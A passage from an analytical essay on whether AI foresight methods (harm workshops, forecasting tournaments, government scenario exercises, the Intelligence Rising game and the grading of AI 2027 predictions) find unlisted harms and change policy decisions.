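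The question about *not* developing a product may be the most useful part of the survey, because ordinary risk workshops don't ask it. About 17% of participants saw no harm in going without the product. Others thought people would lose help with difficult tasks, or lonely people a source of comfort. A ministry considering a ban on companion chatbots should have the loss of comfort on its list of harms, and workshop participants could easily miss it if they drew a futures wheel with "companion chatbots" in the middle.

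Most of these studies took place in rich, English-speaking countries. In the Global AI Dialogues, Michel Hohendanner and colleagues asked laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan to imagine what generative AI could do to education, public services and the arts. Zhou and colleagues report that this work has used futures wheels with over 250 people in six countries. Including more countries should help find harms that depend on local languages, schools or laws. Someone would have to compare the participants' ideas with existing lists to know whether it did, since participation figures can't show this.

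### Stories and a wider range of harms

Stories can make people consider kinds of harm that they would otherwise ignore. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the benefits and harms of an imaginary health product. One group started straight away, another read short AI-generated stories about the product helping and hurting people before starting, and the third read stories and also discussed them with simulated experts.

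The researchers sorted the harms into 17 known types. In the group without stories, three types made up 79.1% of the answers: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Cultural harms, political harms, and technology-assisted violence appeared only in the group that discussed the stories.

To measure how widely the answers were spread, Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type i, the entropy is:

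H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is zero if all the answers are of one type and rises as they spread more evenly across types. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same score. This number is easier to interpret than H.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories only | 2.93 | 8 |
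| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

The differences are large and statistically significant. But the measure can't detect an unlisted harm, because every answer has to go into one of the 17 types. A group that named one familiar example of each type would get the highest possible score.

Participants may also have repeated what they had read. Before writing each story, the language model had to specify a harm and a way for the product to fail. Participants said the stories had drawn their attention to a lack of cultural context and the "masking of feelings". In the paper's example of a simulation, which is the raw material for a story, a diagnostic tool warns a doctor about cultural differences and "emotional masking". If participants learned of these harms from the stories, the harms came from the language model rather than the participants. Using the stories is still worthwhile if the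 aim is to make designers think about more than privacy.

### What a tournament can find

Forecasters can answer only the questions they are given, so whether a tournament finds unlisted harms depends on how the organisers word those questions and what else they ask for. One option is to ask broadly about outcomes. The expert panel's question about whether AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage covers every route to such an event, including routes that nobody has imagined. A good forecaster will raise their probability to allow for those routes, but the forecast won't identify them.

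Broad questions can also show that forecasters have missed something. Suppose they expect that, in one year, 200 to 400 teenagers will need hospital treatment after a crisis involving a chatbot, and the true number is 2,000. They may have misjudged a known cause, or there may be a cause they didn't know about. Somebody would have to read the case files to find out which, but the bad forecast would give them a reason to do so.

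Organisers can also invite participants to suggest questions. The worried and sceptical participants spent two months looking for questions that might change their minds, but they wanted evidence about a known danger. To find new dangers, organisers could offer a prize for the best question about a harm that isn't on a published list, though the judges would face the same problems with measuring novelty.

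Forecasters' written reasons are probably the most promising place to find unlisted AI harms, because explaining a probability requires thinking about how the event could happen. The expert panel collects written reasons in every survey, so it must have thousands of them. Some may describe ways AI could cause harm that are missing from the published lists.

An accuracy score can't show how often forecasters identify unlisted harms, because it ignores their written reasons. To measure this, researchers could have judges check a tournament's written reasons and a workshop's notes on the same product against a list of known harms, without telling the judges which method produced each text. Both groups would need the same amount of time, since a day-long workshop will produce more ideas than a ten-minute form.

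### Going back to the list

The only way to find out whether a new harm is real is to wait and check, as conservation researchers have done. In 2009 the ecologist William Sutherland and colleagues carried out a horizon scan, a search for early signs of important changes, and chose 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife. They reviewed what had happened to these issues in *Ten Years On* (2019). Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

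This is much better evidence than a novelty rating. The group picked out microplastics in 2009, before they were a major topic. But the researchers were partly reviewing their own work, and words like "moderate" leave room for judgement. There was also no comparison list, so we can't tell whether the scan did better than a few well-read students choosing 15 issues would have. And a review that starts from the scan's own list can't show which important issues the scan missed.

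An equivalent test for AI would need a record of harms that someone else compiled, which could come from a database of AI incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) contains 2,034 incidents, collected to help designers find past failures that might be relevant to a new product. Of these, 346 are from a collection covering May 2023 to October 2024, and 1,688 were added for November 2024 to June 2026. Judges could take a list of harms that a workshop produced in autumn 2024 and look for ones that appear among the later incidents but not among earlier ones.

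Tang and colleagues had a language model compare the incidents their system suggested with those from a simpler system. It rated theirs as more relevant in 86.2% of comparisons, and the result was almost as good for products launched later. They didn't test whether the products went on to cause similar harm. A tool that searches past incidents also can't suggest a kind of failure that has never happened.

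For the test to be fair, several methods would have to produce lists of harms for the same products, at the same time and with the same budget. The organisers would then have to seal the lists. They couldn't ask a current language model to imagine that it is 2024, because it may have read about what has happened since. They should also count the incidents that no list predicted, and penalise lists for harms that never appeared, so that a list can't win just by being the longest.

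Incident databases also miss harms, because they depend largely on what journalists and other observers notice. A lawsuit over a teenager's death is much more likely to appear than ten thousand teenagers who are miserable for a month after an update. To detect the second kind of harm, the organisers would need surveys or hospital records, and would have to arrange to collect them before anyone knew which harms mattered.

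Wording may be the hardest part, since many of the harms that workshops list are too vague to check. Even the fairly specific prediction that children will tell toys about abuse and no adult will hear of it needs a number, a date and a way to find the cases before anyone can check it. To make its list checkable, a workshop would have to word each harm almost as carefully as a tournament question.

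## Do foresight exercises change what governments decide?

Listing harms protects people only if someone acts on the list. People who run foresight exercises for governments often say their work had an impact, but "impact" can mean four different things. Suppose a health ministry holds a workshop about companion chatbots.

| Kind of influence | What it might look like | Evidence that would show it |
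| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody read the report | The minister mentions the workshop in a speech | Citations and minutes of meetings |
| Thinking changed | Officials who had worried only about privacy start to worry about sudden shutdowns | The same questions before and after, also put to officials who stayed away |
| The government added or dropped an option | A draft law now requires a month's notice before a shutdown | Earlier and later drafts, and the reasons for the change |
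| An outcome improved | Fewer teenagers need hospital treatment when an app closes | A comparison with a similar country that has no such rule |

We can infer little about one kind of influence from evidence about another. Officials can read a report carefully and carry on as before. An official who attended the workshop can also get a rule into a draft law even if nobody else opens the report.

### Scenarios and forecasts about fish

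The clearest evidence that scenarios affect choices comes from an experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, which meant balancing several objectives under a lot of uncertainty. The tool encouraged all of them to explore a large and varied set of strategies, but it showed some participants forecasts with best-estimate probabilities and others alternative scenarios.

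The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which perform well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to worst-case futures. The study gives little support to the idea that scenarios lead people to explore more widely.

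A robust choice isn't always the better one. In this invented example, scientists put the chance that the fish stock is healthy at 80%:

| Catch limit | Profit if the stock is healthy | Profit if the stock is fragile | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | £100 million | £0 | £80 million |
| Moderate | £70 million | £50 million | £66 million |

Someone who trusts the 80% chance of a healthy stock and cares only about average profit will choose the high limit, while someone focused on the worst case will choose the moderate limit and give up an average of £14 million in profit. But if the true chance of a healthy stock is below 62.5%, the moderate limit is also better on average. Robust strategies are therefore most attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, as with most of the larger risks from AI.

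The experiment shows that scenarios can change which option people recommend. Phadnis and colleagues similarly found a shift towards flexible investments among transport experts. In neither study did participants have to persuade a finance minister or overcome local opposition to their recommendation.

It is also unclear whether organisations that use scenarios end up with more robust strategies. For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), Lempert and other RAND researchers reviewed 52 studies of how scenarios work in practice. They found none that had thoroughly tested this by checking how the organisations later performed. More generally, they found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about scenarios.

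### What evaluators of government foresight found

Many evaluations check only whether people liked an exercise and whether anybody cited it. fp21 describes a 2009 horizon scan for the European Union that identified 370 issues and had 270 outside experts rate them. An early assessment reported that participants were satisfied, that the recommendations had been useful in discussions at the European Commission, and that a 2010 policy paper on innovation cited the final report. The citation shows somebody at the Commission knew about the report, but the paper might have proposed the same policies without it.

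The Commission later added foresight to the EU's guidelines for better regulation in 2021, according to a paper from the European Parliament's research service (Anghel, 2024). This should make officials more likely to consider long-term consequences when they assess a proposed law, but they could also treat it as a formality.

People may discuss a set of scenarios and still soon forget it. Twenty years after a 1997 scenario exercise about New Zealand's health system, researchers asked participants what had come of it. According to fp21, the participants said people had talked about the scenarios briefly and then quickly forgotten them.

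There is some evidence that exercises change how participants think, though most of it is self-reported. A year after a workshop in Mali about the future of local farming, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, and 62% credited it with new behaviour. Only 15% had developed a deeper understanding of systems, which is closer to what scenario planners usually promise. The researchers doubted that the behaviour was new or due to the workshop, and they saw no obvious change in policy.

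An exercise on obesity by the UK's GO-Science came closer to a decision. It tested 17 policy responses in four scenarios covering the next 40 years and found that some existing options were not robust enough, according to the OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta*. Such findings are useful to ministers, and governments now test AI policies in a similar way, as the next section describes. But a government may keep a policy even after an exercise shows that it is weak. Researchers who studied exercises by Dutch provinces and towns struggled to find any connection with later policy.

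Evidence about outcomes is scarcer still, and the best-known studies are about companies. One compared the foresight practices of 70 firms in 2008 with their profitability in 2015. Firms that did about as much foresight as they needed had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for firms that did somewhat too little or too much. The difference may exist because good managers are better at both foresight and making money. A similar comparison would be harder for governments, which have no equivalent of profit.

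The broadest of these evaluations, the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), covered Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The school, commissioned by GO-Science, reviewed the literature, interviewed people in each country, and held a workshop with more than 30 foresight experts. It concluded that policymakers see the value of foresight, but that it is much harder to show that a piece of foresight work directly caused a specific policy change.

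The school was well placed to find such links. It advises organisations on foresight, it chose the countries partly because foresight seemed to influence policy there, and it invited people who had led foresight work themselves. It still found few clear examples, and that result is stronger evidence than it would be coming from a sceptic.

Other international bodies describe a similar gap. In a brief for the United Nations, Maharjan writes that foresight units are now widespread but most remain isolated from core government decisions. The OECD's *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* calls the distance between expertise and implementation the "strategic foresight impact gap".

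### Finland audits its foresight

Foresight should be most likely to influence decisions in Finland, where parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993 and the government sends parliament a report on the future every electoral term. The Finnish Government's *National Foresight in Finland 2020* (2020) describes the national system as highly developed but one-sided, because organisations mainly collect information from their own surroundings.

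The National Audit Office of Finland's *Monitoring of the operating environment and foresight activities to support strategic decision-making* (2022) examined whether the government's foresight work supports strategic decisions. The auditors found that officials used foresight "to some extent" when preparing decisions and sometimes overlooked it. Ministries produced plenty of material, but it was scattered and in low demand. The auditors warned of a downward spiral in which decision-makers ignore foresight, so demand falls, skills don't develop, and the work gets worse. They couldn't compare what agencies spent on foresight because the government's accounts don't record it separately.

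Finland's National Audit Office (Valtiontalouden tarkastusvirasto) made four recommendations and checked on them two years later in *Toimintaympäristön seuranta ja ennakointi strategisen päätöksenteon tukena* (2024).

| Recommendation in 2022 | Position in December 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Agree on what foresight means, and track its costs and staff time | Partly met; ministries had no official definition and no common way to track costs |
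| Run joint pilot projects to support policy | Met; for example, four ministries had started a project on Russia's futures |
| Put one body in charge of coordinating sources | On course, with a shared digital platform due in 2025 |
| Create demand among the people who prepare and make decisions | Partly met; a 2024 guide recommends that officials check what foresight can add |

The Prime Minister's Office decided not to track what foresight costs. It argued that foresight is hard to separate from other work and should ideally be an inseparable part of drafting laws and preparing for emergencies. This is a reasonable description of good foresight, but it makes the work almost impossible to evaluate, because nobody can judge whether it was worth the money without knowing what it cost and which parts of a law came from it.

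The follow-up relied on the Prime Minister's Office's own answers. It lists improvements in the supply of foresight and in procedure, including a new platform and a new guide. These make it easier for officials to use foresight, but they don't show that any decision changed as a result.

*Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045* (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2026) is the parliamentary committee's review of the government's latest report. All the ministries worked together on the report's four scenarios for 2045, which include a world of rival blocs and a world run by technology giants. The experts who gave evidence mostly thought the work was systematic and of high quality, but many found it too general. It gave no probabilities for the scenarios or the forces behind them, which they said made it harder for decision-makers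 to set priorities.

The government uses the material in at least eight kinds of work, including its mid-term review, strategy sessions, the drafting of laws and risk management. That is good evidence that officials consult it. To show that it also changes their decisions, the government could publish a few examples of proposals it changed or abandoned as a result.

### When officials use foresight

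Evaluators mostly agree on what helps foresight exercises influence decisions, including a sponsor with authority. The OECD's *The strategic foresight system of the Government of Flanders, Belgium* recommends support from leaders and an explicit mandate for coordination. The School of International Futures found that political champions were particularly important in governments where power is centralised.

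Foresight work can lose its political champion in an election. Lithuania used foresight to prepare a national vision for 2050, which would have to last through several changes of government. Research cited by the OECD found that new governments there have little enthusiasm for their predecessors' visions, and that no hard rule requires them to take those visions into account.

Foresight work can also arrive too late to affect a decision. Canada's foresight centre estimates that a study of a complex issue takes two to 12 months, according to fp21, so a minister who has to decide in six weeks can't wait for one. The Finnish auditors favour work that decision-makers commission for a particular decision, because everybody then knows the question and the deadline. But a ministry that only gets answers to its own questions is unlikely to hear about a harm it hasn't thought of. The auditors see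 regular, general reports as a complement to commissioned work, which seems right.

It also helps if the people who will make the decision take part. The RAND researchers concluded that the main effects, such as greater awareness and second thoughts about old assumptions, often come from developing the scenarios rather than from the published report. An afternoon workshop with the right officials may therefore influence a decision more than a long report sent afterwards.

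These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from case studies and practitioners' experience. A minister who sponsors an exercise on companion chatbots may already want to regulate them. The exercise will then appear influential even if the minister would have proposed the same law without it. One way to check is to have the minister write down a preferred policy before the workshop.

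When foresight exercises fail to change decisions, the reasons are familiar from most attempts to bring evidence into government. Urgent problems crowd out distant ones, and no ministry takes responsibility for a question that cuts across several. Foresight also relies on stories and other qualitative material that many policymakers aren't used to treating as evidence. In companies, managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they can do nothing about, so a frightening scenario is probably wasted if the workshop doesn't also propose a response.

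Covid-19 is the most damaging example of foresight exercises having far too little effect on governments. Pandemics had appeared in many exercises and official lists of risks, yet the School of International Futures found that governments had failed to act on the warnings or to keep paying attention to them.

### Did scenarios prepare the Coast Guard for 9/11?

The United States Coast Guard is one of the better examples of success with foresight exercises. It held a scenario exercise called Project Long View in 1998 and has run similar exercises regularly since 2003, with more than 1,000 staff taking part. fp21 reports that some of the 1998 planning allowed the Coast Guard to adapt quickly after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

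The order of events supports this claim, since the planning came three years before the attacks. But crediting the scenarios with the Coast Guard's response would need a specific plan in the 1998 documents, records of officers using it in 2001, and some reason to think the officers wouldn't have done the same without it.

The last of these is the hardest to establish. After the attacks, any agency responsible for ports and coasts would have come under enormous pressure to change quickly. The best comparison would be a similar agency that faced the same pressure without having used scenarios, but the US has only one Coast Guard. Interviews can't fully replace that comparison, because hindsight bias can distort how people remember their old plans.

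Agencies run so many exercises that some success stories could also be due to chance. In 2018, 18 US federal agencies reported using at least one foresight method. Suppose each had an independent 10% chance of having held an exercise that resembled the next big crisis. The chance that at least one had done so would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). A fair count would include the exercises that missed. A US commission on national security, which warned in 1999 of a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11, examined 20 earlier scenario studies and found that they mostly projected the concerns of their own time into the future.

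It's still quite likely that Project Long View helped the Coast Guard. Participants said it had made them think more about the future in their daily work, and an agency can act faster when it already has a plan. There is reasonable evidence that the project changed how participants thought, weaker evidence that it changed the options the Coast Guard had ready, and very little evidence that it made the coast safer.

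The evidence from Singapore is weaker. The School of International Futures cites the country's long experience with foresight and its quick recovery from the global financial crisis as a sign that foresight is valuable, but names no policy that connects the two. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures and Strategic Foresight Unit both date from 2010, after the worst of the crisis, so any credit would have to go to earlier foresight work. A small trading economy could also have recovered quickly for many other reasons.

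### Shared understanding as a result

Many people who work in foresight would say that looking for changed policies misses the main benefit, which is that officials from different ministries spend days working out together what might happen, and learn each other's vocabulary and whom to call. One participant in the school's workshop said that "Scenarios are only a bridge to policy" and that the scenarios are set aside while the recommendations last. If so, an exercise could have an effect but leave hardly any trace in the documents.

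Experts similarly told the Finnish committee that preparing the government's report had helped create a common language across ministries. A common language would be valuable in an emergency that no scenario had described, because officials would have to agree quickly on what was happening.

People can use the same scenarios without sharing an understanding of them. Researchers who observed a project at a Dutch planning institute found three contradictory interpretations of the two axes underlying the scenarios. The team never resolved the disagreement and produced several publications that treated the axes differently. Asking participants whether they shared an understanding would probably not have revealed these contradictions.

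A better measure would have officials answer separately. The Finnish report lists 14 critical uncertainties, such as the future of the EU, migration and new technology. Before and after an exercise, each official could privately pick the five that matter most for government policy. Two people choosing at random would have about 1.8 in common on average (5 × 5 ÷ 14). If the average overlap between ministries rose from 2 to 3.5 among officials who took part, but stayed at 2 among those still waiting for their turn, the exercise would have created some agreement. Asking again a year later would show whether that agreement had lasted longer than New Zealand's.

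Participants can also agree because they have all overlooked the same thing. Some of the Finnish experts worried that aiming for a shared picture could make the work less imaginative. So the organisers should also give officials a problem that wasn't in any of the scenarios. They might say that a companion chatbot with a million users has shut down overnight, and ask each ministry separately what it would do in the first 24 hours and which ministry should take charge. Judges who don't know who attended the exercise could then check whether the plans fit together, or whether some tasks, such as calling the schools, are missing because each ministry assumed another would do them.

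## What have scenario exercises and role-play games about AI achieved?

People in government have read and used the best-known exercises about AI, but in their published accounts the organisers don't name a law or budget that changed as a result. The exercises have mostly produced scenarios for other people to work with and some strong impressions among participants.

### Five futures for a summit

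In 2023 the Government Office for Science quickly put together scenarios to inform the UK government's AI Safety Summit that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) says the office consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and policymaking. The office built the scenarios from five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would control it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

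Two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by checking which outcomes could plausibly occur together, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses.

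GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. It wanted to test policies in futures where the UK government had not yet intervened, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require intervention. This omission makes sense for stress-testing, but it made the scenarios a poor basis for asking the public about AI. When a research company showed the five scenarios to members of the public, they put safety first and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, as could be expected of people who had just considered five troubled futures.

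The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update dated 15 June, says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies. In its one detailed example, which uses the updated set, the Department of Health and Social Care took the three scenarios with the most advanced AI, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each would mean for patients and staff. The department left out the two scenarios in which progress slows, so it couldn't find out which plans would waste money if it did. The case study explains how the department adapted the scenarios, but not which health policies passed the test or what the department changed as a result.

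The update also shows how quickly scenarios about AI go out of date. "Slow Burn" replaced "AI Disappoints" because GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even in this scenario, the slowest of the set, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, but it is still "limited at producing novel insights". Three months after publication, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. This doesn't clearly contradict the scenario, which allows for AI to beat experts where a computer can check the answer, as in parts of mathematics, but the scenario may already underestimate the pace of AI progress.

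Companion chatbots feature in GO-Science's scenarios for both slow and fast AI progress. Many young people rely on AI companions in "Slow Burn", and many prefer them to human friends in "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at almost everything. So concern about these chatbots doesn't seem to depend on how fast AI improves. But an official with this concern would have to work out the details alone, because GO-Science warns that the uncertainties behind its scenarios don't explicitly focus on social effects such as loneliness.

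### The OECD's top tens

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, announced an Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was one of its three chairs, and it grew to more than 65 members. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the group's September 2023 meeting, members gave 131 possible risks, benefits and policies two scores from 0 to 10, one for importance and one for how much like-minded governments could do about them. OECD staff took items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for "actionability" and turned them into descriptions of desirable and undesirable futures. Members used scenarios based on these descriptions to look for helpful policies.

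Members had to combine an effect's size and probability in a single importance rating, so an 8 could mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. The selection also removed grave risks that governments can do little about. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability doesn't mean low priority. Some also suspected that people had given high ratings to topics they already knew, such as AI safety.

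The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), published that November, sets out ten priority benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities, including clearer rules on liability and "red lines" for AI. The nearest thing to a documented effect is a public consultation on risk thresholds, such as an amount of computing power above which a developer must report to the government. The chairs and staff launched it after some members asked for more work on thresholds at a June 2024 meeting, described in another OECD (2024) summary. The consultation put the subject on the agenda but did not set a rule.

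One member at the June meeting suggested exploring "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically but old problems remain. Companion chatbots would be a good subject for such a scenario, because a chatbot that is wonderful company but still makes things up could do a lot of harm without being superintelligent.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Participants in a role-play game make decisions inside a scenario and deal with the consequences. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys ways of thinking about AI's future and concludes that participatory methods such as role-play are perhaps the most promising, if they are realistic and use data. Avin also helped design Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes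 the game's rules and what happened in 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

Most games have 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn represents about two years and goes like this:

1. The teams negotiate. Each then chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from giving visas to researchers to blockading Taiwan, and teams with AI research capacity divide it among projects.
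2. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their own choices secret.
3. The facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and often rolling dice.

Technical progress follows a "technology tree" with four levels and two lanes. One lane is for AI that understands language and the world, and the other is for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams advance by assigning research to the next step. New products bring "concerns", or harmful side effects, which players can try to reduce. The fourth level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and the story ends badly if any team's system is unsafe.

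Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. The breakdown has no category for governments, although three groups are listed as "other". At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

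### What the players did

Across the games, companies repeatedly told governments that safety was vital and then neglected it until late in the game, and teams repeatedly stole each other's research. When one side was about to deploy the most powerful AI, the side that was behind often attacked. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Some players agreed to pause earlier, and those games tended to end better.

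These patterns are weak evidence about real states and companies, partly because the rules encourage many of them.

| Pattern in play | What in the game may help explain it |
| --- | --- |
| Companies race each other | Teams have conditions for winning, and some advances speed up further research |
| Governments react to problems too late | The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
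| China takes over its AI companies more easily than the US does | The facilitator makes the US team pass extra checks, which represent Congress or the courts |
| Somebody breaks the treaty | The facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it wants to cheat |

The rules may be realistic, since it probably is harder for an American president to nationalise Microsoft. But the designers knew that before anyone played, so watching it happen 43 times provides no further evidence for it.

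Some patterns in the games don't come from the rules. Players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit together and plan as one, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. But most players came from Europe and North America, so this may only show how people there imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

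The findings are weaker than the number of games suggests. If 43 independent teams had all refused to wait, that would be good evidence that fewer than about 7% of such teams would wait (0.933⁴³ is roughly 0.05). But it would be evidence about players, who lose nothing if their AI destroys the world in the game and may enjoy seeing it happen. The games also weren't independent. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and then wrote up their own recollections. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who hadn't run any games, collected their answers separately before they discussed them, which helps a little.

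### What a game can teach

Players can still learn a lot from a game whose results don't predict anything. A team that leads the race for hours and then loses its research to hackers will probably remember to ask about security. A player who signs a treaty and then finds out that another team cheated has a good reason to ask how anyone would verify a real one. Players on government teams often couldn't think of effective regulations in time. Real officials might not do as badly, but those who had struggled with the task in a game would know what to prepare.

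The game may also have given players a better sense of how fast AI would progress than most forecasts did. In 2020 the designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to surprise people. By 2024 the exaggerated pace had proved more accurate than their real expectations. They were less accurate about which companies would lead, since the teams represent large companies like Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups made many of the best products.

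There is little documented evidence of the effect on players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that large changes of belief are possible and that many players became humbler about planning, but they present these as facilitators' impressions and refer to a separate study using surveys and interviews. They also report that players began with worries such as privacy and moved on to catastrophe, which they regard as a sign that the game broadened players' views. That shift is unsurprising, because one of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk and its technology tree leads to radically transformative AI.

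The clearest change was in the three facilitators, who became much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if Western countries kept their autonomy. They may have learned something true, but the change may also have come from imagining the same future dozens of times, since Tetlock's experts found futures more likely after imagining them.

### Grading AI 2027

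*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first in a forecasting initiative run by RAND. The scenario draws partly on tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis around a table, so some of the doubts about patterns in play apply to it too.

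In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
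| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's forecast, but scores on the coding benchmark rose only about a fifth as much as expected. Computing power grew mostly on pace, while AI sped up AI research less than forecast. Most of the descriptive claims held up well. In the scenario, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and few people used them as personal assistants, which is a fair description of 2025.

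The 65% figure depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which seems reasonable. A bigger problem is that progress on METR's time horizon was 104% as fast as predicted when compared with a typical run of the authors' model, but only 66% as fast when compared with the line on their published graph, which contained an error. Anyone who judged the scenario by its graph would use the lower figure.

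Readers argued about the vaguer claims. One commenter gave a B− or B to the prediction that companies would "frequently" update their models, because nobody had defined the word. The scenario did somewhat better on speed by the estimate that Todd cited, 70–90%.

At 65% of the original pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly. Some of their own forecasts were later still, with Lifland's median date for full automation of coding in the early 2030s.

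These grades are weak evidence about whether the alarming part of the story will happen, just as short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not show whose long-run estimates to believe.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. This is good evidence that the scenario reached the top of the US government, but not that it changed policy.

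### Whose worries?

Critics say that vivid scenarios draw attention to whatever their organisers already feared. Avin similarly complains that fiction can "anchor us to extreme, implausible or misleading narratives" and crowd out better ones. He borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for debates that swing between utopia and catastrophe and skip everything in the middle. Several members of the OECD's group also thought people were paying too much attention to AGI. GO-Science seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since its 2026 update adds a scenario, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

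The usual reply is that everyone who plans for AI makes assumptions, and writing a scenario at least puts them on paper. It is hard to challenge an official's assumption that chatbots will stay much as they are if the official never states it. GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and lists what it changed between editions, so a department that disagrees can say exactly where. *AI 2027* made enough precise claims for its authors to find that they had overestimated the pace of progress on most of them.

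The reply is convincing for numbers that people can look up later, but much less so for an afternoon's workshop. GO-Science tells users that they need to do some "suspending disbelief" to get value from its scenarios, which is nearly the opposite of challenging the scenarios. A game of Intelligence Rising lasts four to five hours on average, and many of its important assumptions are rulings the facilitator makes on the spot. Players can object to a ruling, but they can't see how the game would have gone without it.

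Writing down assumptions also doesn't help players challenge the treatment of subjects that the organisers left out. A player could dispute the odds that an advanced AI is safe, because the game includes a roll for it, but players won't dispute how the game handles a teenager's grief over a discontinued chatbot if the subject never comes up.

Organisers could test the criticism by randomly assigning some groups to the existing game and others to a version designed by sceptics, in which progress stalls at the second level and most of the harm comes from ordinary products. Every group would then advise the government on how to spend the same budget. If the two sets of groups gave similar advice, the organisers' worries would matter less than critics think. If each set mainly wanted protection from whatever its game's designers feared, a minister should treat the advice as coming from the designers.

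## Do decision-makers use probability forecasts?

US intelligence agencies had their own prediction market for ten years but hardly used its forecasts. From 2010, staff could use the agencies' classified network to trade shares in events such as a North Korean nuclear test. If a share that pays one point when the test happens trades at 0.6, the traders collectively put the chance of a test at about 60%. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

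For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had become of these forecasts. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the prediction market only 10 to 20 times. The market may have had more influence than the citations show, because an analyst could check the price and adjust a report without mentioning it. But the agencies didn't fight to keep the market. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took charge of it at first, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that its job was research, not running a permanent service, and funding ended in 2020.

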